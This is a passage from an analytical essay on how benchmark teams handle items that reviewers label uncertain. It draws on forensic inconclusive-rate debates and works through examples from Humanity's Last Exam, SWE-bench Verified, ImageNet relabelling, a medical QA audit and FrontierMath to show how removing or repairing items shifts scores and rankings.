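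That qualification matters because r falls when researchers choose a wider range of difficulty, even if the examiners stay the same. The ratio can also miss habits that examiners share. Among firearm examiners who never made such eliminations, nearly everyone gave an inconclusive verdict on nearly every different-gun comparison. Their inconclusive rates hardly varied, so the simple version of r was only 0.25, although a common policy was probably the main cause of those verdicts. The model-based version was 0.995 for the same group. Because the two versions differ so much, neither is a safe basis for a failure rate.

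Biedermann (2026), in *'Inconclusives': Divide and Conquer?*, welcomes the attention to patterns but objects to the interpretation. He argues that "inconclusive" is something an examiner says, and that a comparison can be difficult without being inconclusive. He also asks how a proportion of these answers can be potential errors across a study if no single one is an error. Calling the result a failure rate helps, but users then have to understand how it differs from an error rate. He would abandon the three-way scale and have examiners report how strongly the marks support one explanation over the other.

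### What carries over to benchmark items

The forensic researchers knew which gun had been used before the test began. Benchmark reviewers are trying to find out whether an item is valid, and their combined verdict is often the only standard available. A team therefore can't calculate true-positive or true-negative rates for its reviewers from ordinary labels. If four reviewers label an item valid and a fifth labels it uncertain, calling the fifth label an error assumes that the majority is right. Biedermann and Kotsoglou's objection to expert panels is therefore stronger here than in forensic science.

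Their argument that there is no third state applies less easily to benchmark items. A cartridge case has one true source even if nobody can identify it, but the oganesson question may have no single right answer. If a team defines every ambiguous item as invalid, there are again only two states. The chemist who finds the oganesson question ambiguous should then label it invalid, and only reviewers who can't tell whether an item is valid, such as the mathematician with the topology question, should use "uncertain".

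Once a team has written such a rule, it can apply Swofford and colleagues' idea of conformance. The chemist's "uncertain" label would be inappropriate under that rule, and the mathematician's would be appropriate. The team can check this by reading the reviewers' reasons, without knowing which items are valid.

The ratio r can also be calculated without knowing the correct labels. If several reviewers label many of the same items, it can show whether a few of them use "uncertain" far more than their colleagues. A low r is less informative. In the 100-item table from the kappa example, each of the two reviewers labelled 18 items uncertain, so the variance between reviewers is zero and so is r. The formula would therefore attribute every uncertain label to the items. Yet 18 of the 27 items labelled uncertain got that label from only one reviewer, while the other chose valid or invalid.

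A benchmark team that wants real error rates can run a small forensic-style test. It could take items whose answers a computer can verify, change the reference answer in half of them, and mix them all into the normal review. The team would then count the valid, uncertain and invalid labels given to sound and altered items in a three-by-two table. Reviewers already expect to find faults, so hiding the test would be easier than in a crime laboratory. However, the table would show only how well reviewers catch wrong answer keys, and an altered key is probably easier to spot than a mistake the question's author overlooked.

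## What removing uncertain items does to a benchmark and its scores

Some teams report how many items are uncertain, then delete those items and score models only on the rest. This only makes the benchmark smaller if the uncertain items are much like the others, but if they are harder or come mostly from a few subjects, scores change even though no model has changed.

The effect on one model's score follows the same pattern as the error in the decided-only rate. Let u be the share of items removed, K the model's score on the kept items and R its score on the removed ones. Then:

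rise in score = u × (K − R)

If the team removes a fifth of the benchmark, and a model scores 30% on the removed items and 50% on the rest, its score rises from 46% to 50%.

Removing uncertain items reverses the order of two models only if the leader's advantage came from those items. If a fraction u of the items is removed, a model that leads by D points on the whole benchmark falls behind only if it led by more than D/u points on the removed items. Removing a fifth of the items reverses a 1-point lead only if the leader was more than 5 points ahead on that fifth. Removing 4% reverses it only if the leader was more than 25 points ahead on the removed items.

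### The 689 uncertain questions in Humanity's Last Exam

Zhai and colleagues sorted the 2,500 questions in Humanity's Last Exam into 668 that were sound as published, 1,143 that they revised and 689 that stayed uncertain. (The counts differ slightly between versions of the paper, and these are the current ones.) A question counted as uncertain if settling it would have required any of the following:

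- an assumption that is not standard in the field
- an authoritative outside reference
- a ruling between experts who still disagreed
- knowledge that the reviewers did not have

The first of these suggests a fault in the question, while the last describes the reviewers. The team tagged each uncertain question with the source of the doubt and the expertise needed to resolve it, which should let other researchers separate the two kinds. The paper doesn't include the number of questions with each tag.

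A question could also be labelled uncertain because of its subject. The team attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, where it thought experts could check a correction objectively. It generally put doubtful questions from other fields straight into the uncertain group, so a history question with a plainly wrong answer key could have ended up there because nobody was assigned to fix it.

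The labels for the reference answers differ sharply between fields:

| Field | Valid | Invalid | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 59.6% | 36.8% | 3.6% |
| Biology and medicine | 58.6% | 38.2% | 3.2% |
| Physics, engineering, humanities and "other" | Under 30% each | The remainder | Roughly 67% to 75% each |

These percentages cover only the 1,832 questions outside the verified group, so they don't mean that 37% of all the mathematics answers were wrong. Among these questions, reviewers could usually reach a verdict on a mathematics answer but not on an engineering one.

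The worked solutions suggest why. Reviewers labelled about two-thirds of them invalid in mathematics and in biology, but almost none in engineering or the humanities, where they labelled around three-quarters uncertain. The true error rates are unlikely to differ that much, so "uncertain" in engineering and the humanities probably often means that nobody checked closely enough to find a fault. Physics is harder to explain, because it was one of the five fields eligible for repair and 67% of its worked solutions were still uncertain.

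### How removal changes the subject mix

Deleting the 689 questions would shift Humanity's Last Exam toward mathematics and biology. The paper gives percentages for each field but not the number of questions in each, so readers can't calculate the exact shift from it.

Suppose a benchmark has 600 mathematics questions and 400 engineering questions, and reviewers are uncertain about 3.6% of the mathematics answers and 70% of the engineering answers, close to the rates in the table. Removing the uncertain questions leaves 578 in mathematics and 120 in engineering, which raises the mathematics share from 60% to 83%. Applying these rates to Humanity's Last Exam would overstate the shift, because its 668 verified questions would all stay.

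Suppose a model gets 50% of the mathematics questions and 30% of the engineering questions right, and does equally well on certain and uncertain questions within each field. Removing the uncertain questions raises its overall score from 42.0% to 46.6%, only because mathematics makes up a larger share of the remaining questions.

A team can avoid this by publishing a score for each field, or by giving each field the weight it had before the removal. With the original weights of 60% and 40%, the model in the example still scores 42.0%. But weighting can't help if the remaining engineering questions aren't typical of the original set, for example if they are the ones whose answers appear in a textbook.

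### Which questions the published scores cover

Zhai and colleagues tested models on the original and corrected versions of the benchmark, using only questions without images. The table shows accuracy on the full set and on the items whose question or answer they had revised.

| Model | Full set, original | Full set, corrected | Revised subset, original | Revised subset, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
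| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The scores suggest that the corrected full set still includes the uncertain questions, and the paper never says they were removed. If the full set contains the same questions before and after correction, each model's gain on it should equal its gain on the revised subset multiplied by that subset's share of the questions. For five of the seven models, the full-set gain is almost exactly 26% of the subset gain. If the team had dropped hundreds of uncertain questions, each model's gain would also have depended on how well it did on them, and the ratios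 would be unlikely to match so closely.

The other two ratios are 29% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 24% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen ratio may come from an error in the table, because the gain reported for Qwen in the text gives 26%. Qwen's original scores are also identical to those of Claude Opus 4.5 on both sets, which looks like a copying error.

The gains of 8 to 12 points therefore probably come from repairing questions, with the uncertain ones still in the test. The paper doesn't report how models score on the 689 uncertain questions, so the effect of removing them is unknown, but it could be large. If they make up 27.6% of the test and GPT-5.2 gets 20% of them right, removing them would raise its corrected score from 43% to 52%, nearly as much as the repairs did.

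Many of the 1,143 revisions probably couldn't have affected scores. If the 26% share held for all 2,500 questions, the team would have changed the question or answer in about 650 of them. The other 500 or so revisions would have changed only the rationale, which standard marking ignores.

Correcting the questions broke the suspicious tie but otherwise left the full-set ranking unchanged. It also brought some models closer together, with GPT-5.2's gap to Gemini 3 Pro shrinking from 7 points to 5. After the corrections, Gemini led Claude Opus 4.6 by only 1.4 points. Removing the uncertain questions would reverse that order if Gemini were more than about 5 points ahead on them, which is quite possible for two models with different strengths.

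### Two-thirds of SWE-bench

OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having developers review 1,699 tasks and removing 68.3% of them. At least one developer objected to the description in 38.3% of the tasks, and in 61.1% at least one objected that the tests might reject good solutions. One serious objection was enough to remove a task, so the removed tasks include both broken ones and ones the developers merely disagreed about.

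OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 16% of the original benchmark and 33.2% of the new one, using the best publicly available program for running it as a coding agent. With u at 0.683 and K at 33.2%, the formula for the rise in score gives an R, the score on the removed tasks, of about 8%. Tasks that OpenAI removed therefore made up about a third of GPT-4o's original successes. This calculation assumes that the reviewed tasks were typical of the original benchmark and that the 500 published tasks were typical of those that passed.

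Filtering also removed most of the long tasks. The developers estimated how long each task would take an experienced engineer, assuming that nothing was wrong with it. They put 377 of the 1,699 tasks (22%) at an hour or more. Only 45 of these are in SWE-bench Verified, although OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could. That is about 12% of the long tasks, compared with 37% of the shorter ones. Long tasks plausibly have more faults, because they have more requirements that the description could omit and more behaviour to test. Reviewers may also find it easier to object to something in a complicated task.

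To check whether the higher score came only from the easier mix of tasks, OpenAI compared results within each band of estimated difficulty, averaging over several agent programs. Scores rose within the bands, most clearly in the two easiest, which had the most tasks. If only the proportions of easy and hard tasks had changed, scores within each band would have stayed about the same, as they did for SWE-bench Lite, an earlier and easier subset.

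The smaller share of long tasks explains at most about 3 of the 17 points that GPT-4o gained. The effect would be largest if GPT-4o could solve no task that would take an hour or more. Based on the published numbers, it must then have solved 20.6% of the shorter tasks to reach 16% overall. With long tasks reduced to 9% of the benchmark, its score would have risen to 18.7%. There may also have been a shift towards easier tasks among the shorter ones.

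This is good evidence that OpenAI removed many unfair tasks, but it doesn't show that most of the removed tasks were unfair. The bands are broad, and the harder tasks within a band may have been the ones that attracted objections.

### Faults that survived the removal

Even this strict removal left faulty tasks behind. OpenAI's 2026 audit found about 82 faulty tasks among the 138 that o3 had not solved consistently, although all three reviewers had passed each of those tasks in 2024.

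OpenAI found that 35.5% of the audited tasks had tests that required particular details of the code, and 18.8% had tests for features missing from the description. One task came from a fix for three separate bugs in a mathematics function. The description covered only one of the bugs, but the tests covered all three, so models that fixed only the described bug failed.

The best published score at the time was 80.9%, or about 404 of the 500 tasks. If the leading model had solved none of the 82 faulty tasks, removing them would have raised its score to 97%. But a model may pass a faulty task from memory, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with some of the 31 nearly impossible tasks it solved. If the leading model had solved 31 of the 82 faulty tasks, removing all 82 would have raised its score to only 89%. Another round of deletion therefore wouldn't have shown clearly how good the model was, and OpenAI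 stopped reporting scores on the benchmark instead.

### The case for testing only on agreed items

Supporters of removal argue that an item without a settled answer can't provide a fair test. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman make this case for language data in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models* (2009). They divide items into easy ones, on which annotators always agree, and hard ones, on which each annotator in effect tosses a coin. If two programs do equally well on the easy items, any difference between them on the hard ones is luck. They therefore recommend comparing programs only on items the annotators agree on, and keeping hard items for improving the theory behind the labels.

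Their model also shows why leaving out the disagreements doesn't remove all the noise. Two people tossing coins will sometimes match, and the item then looks easy. If d items show disagreement and p is the chance that annotators match on a hard item, the expected number of hard items hidden among the agreed ones is:

d × p / (1 − p)

Suppose two people label 1,000 items with two equally common labels and disagree on 100. With p at 0.5, another 100 hard items are probably hidden among the 900 agreed ones, or 11% of them. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman put the figure at up to 13.8% with 95% confidence. Two equally good programs could then differ by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9 percentage points, by luck. The limit of 35 comes from a deliberately cautious inequality, and the more usual normal approximation would give about 16.

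Adding annotators helps because a larger group of people who are guessing will rarely all choose the same label. If five annotators all agree on 660 of 1,000 items, those 660 items contain at most 5% noise at the same level of confidence, even though kappa is only about 0.64. A benchmark team can therefore have a clean subset of items despite a mediocre agreement coefficient.

The paper acknowledges that it simplifies by assuming experts label hard items by coin toss. This assumption leaves out shared mistakes. For example, the three developers who passed each of the 82 faulty SWE-bench tasks may all have overlooked the same mismatch between the description and the tests. Three reviewers labelling by coin toss would rarely all agree, whereas reviewers who overlook the same problem would agree every time.

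The argument for removal also depends on why an item is uncertain. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman were thinking of labels such as "metaphor", where a borderline case may have no correct label until linguists refine the concept. They contrast this with medicine, where a patient presumably has a definite condition even if doctors can't diagnose it. The oganesson question is like the borderline metaphor, and removing it does little harm. The topology question that stumped a mathematician from another field is closer to the medical case because it has a right answer, and a model that finds that answer should get credit.

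### Mislabelled photographs and difficult ones

A team that removes every troublesome item loses good difficult items along with faulty ones, and usually can't tell how many of each. *Hard or Mislabeled?* measures this for ImageNet, a collection of photographs that each have one of 1,000 labels. People have relabelled its 50,000 validation images twice, so the researcher could compare the original labels with later human judgements.

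He tested 66 image-recognition models trained on ImageNet labels. All 66 got 1,892 of the images wrong. The main relabelling gave a clear verdict on 1,833 of these:

- The original label was wrong for 61%, compared with 11.1% of all images.
- Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects, so a model could reasonably have named another one.
- Only 11%, or 204 images, showed a single correctly labelled object that none of the models recognised.

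Deleting all 1,892 images would remove far more bad labels than difficult photographs. But the 204 difficult photographs would be a serious loss for a researcher studying what image-recognition models still can't do.

In a second test, the researcher ran 36 other models on 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 models had got wrong, and their accuracy was 22%. Accuracy doubled to 44% when he kept only the 444 images for which both relabellings agreed that the labelled class was the only one present. The verified images were therefore still hard, but much of the original difficulty had come from images with wrong labels or several objects. This strict rule discarded 92% of the images, presumably including some valid ones.

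The uncertain images made little difference in the first test, where the 59 without a clear verdict could move the share of wrong labels only between 60% and 63%. They mattered much more in a smaller check of 200 images from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because a model had misclassified them. The single annotator marked 60 of the images unclear and found wrong labels in 10% of the rest. Across all 200 images, the share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7%, if all the unclear images are labeled correctly, to 37%, if none are, so leaving them out may or may not hide a serious problem.

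People were also unsure about roughly 3% of the images that every model missed, compared with 2% of all images. The difference is small, but it suggests that uncertain images aren't a random sample of the collection. Teams that keep only items that models fail, as Humanity's Last Exam did, have a particular reason to worry about this, because those items are more likely to have wrong labels.

### Why rankings may hardly move

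*From Small to Large* reports what happened to medical scores when the researchers removed questions with disputed answer keys. The AI model that checked the keys saw only the question, the options and the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the key, then looked at every objection. Of the 612 questions audited, 125 stayed flagged. Most of these would fit an uncertain label better than an invalid one:

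| Reason for the flag | Questions |
|---|---|
| Question ambiguous or flawed | 63 |
| Another option equally defensible | 37 |
| Key wrong | 22 |
| Key outdated | 3 |

Removing all 125 items from the set of 3,076 raised every model's accuracy by two to three points. The twelve models stayed in the same order, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% now scored 89.87% and 89.56%.

The rise in scores is weak evidence that the flags were right. All twelve models missed the same 65 of the 125 questions, and removing any 65 questions that every model misses raises scores by the same amount, whether the keys are wrong or the questions are very hard. For the best model, those 65 account for about 1.9 points of the rise. Removing them can't change the ranking, because it multiplies every score by the same factor.

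The other 60 flagged questions were among those on which the four leading models disagreed, so removing them could change the models' ranking. The published percentages imply that DeepSeek V4 Pro had matched the answer key on 28 of the 125 flagged questions and DeepSeek V4 Flash on 19. Removing the flagged questions therefore broke the tie in Flash's favor, but a difference of nine questions is far too small to show that Flash is better at medicine.

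A stable ranking is therefore weak evidence that removal was harmless. The team removed only 4% of the questions, and more than half of those couldn't have affected the order. No clinician confirmed the audit's flags, and 2,464 questions were left unexamined. The audit flagged none of the 60 questions it included that every model had answered correctly, so the unexamined questions that all the models got right probably have fewer problems.

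### Repairing items instead

A team that can identify an item's error may be able to correct the item and keep it. Epoch AI, a research group that runs the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath, did this in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), an audit found errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338.

| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Left if all faulty problems had been removed |
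|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 172 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 31 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 203 |

Deleting every faulty problem would have removed 147 of the benchmark's 350 problems, but Epoch AI repaired all but 12 of them. Most of the 12 came from the most difficult tier, where it removed 7 of the 19 faulty problems, compared with 5 of 128 in the easier tiers. Epoch AI doesn't explain the difference, but a research-level problem is presumably harder to correct without writing a new one.

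Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that scores rose across the board after the repairs, while model rankings stayed similar. Claude Fable 5 reached 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4. If every error in the original version had made the recorded answer wrong, a model that solved every problem correctly would have scored only 58%. The original version therefore made it hard to tell a nearly perfect model from a much weaker one.

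The audit also shows that many faulty items can go unmarked as uncertain. Epoch AI's earlier description of the benchmark reports that second reviews of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. An AI-assisted review then flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, according to a May 2026 notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, and the figure after human review was 42%. Deleting only the problems that the earlier reviewers doubted would have left most of the faulty problems in the benchmark.

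Repairing labels is also risky, because a partial correction can raise scores more than a complete one. *Hard or Mislabeled?* found this for ImageNet-Hard, another set of photographs that models get wrong. When the researcher accepted the new labels as well as the old ones, the best model's accuracy rose from 62.5% to 70.5%. When he accepted only the new labels, and left out photographs that showed none of the 1,000 classes, it rose from 64.3% to 65.3%. With only the new labels, the model gained credit for some answers that had been wrongly marked incorrect, but lost nearly as much for answers that had matched a wrong label.

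People who repair items may also shift the answer key towards answers that models already give. For Humanity's Last Exam, Zhai and colleagues asked an AI model to suggest corrections and showed it earlier responses from other models. Human experts made the final decision and had independent proposals from two expert teams, which limits the risk. But if the experts accepted a wrong correction that matched those earlier responses, the models that gave them would have gained points for a mistake.

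An uncertain item is harder to repair than one with a known fault because nobody has established what the correct version should be. More expertise may settle the topology question without rewording it. The oganesson question would have to be reworded to remove its ambiguities, but much of its difficulty lies in guessing what the writer meant, so the clarified question would test something else. Zhai and colleagues ruled out repairs that changed what a question was meant to test. A team with the same rule would have to remove the oganesson question or leave it marked uncertain.

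Removal is at least easy to apply to old results. Anyone with a model's answers to each item can drop some items and recalculate the score. A corrected answer key or marking program can also be applied to saved answers. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in its marking program for one of the hardest problems and could re-mark the solutions that models had already submitted, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. But if the wording of a question changes, the old answers are to a different question, so every model has to take it again, and some older models may no longer be available.
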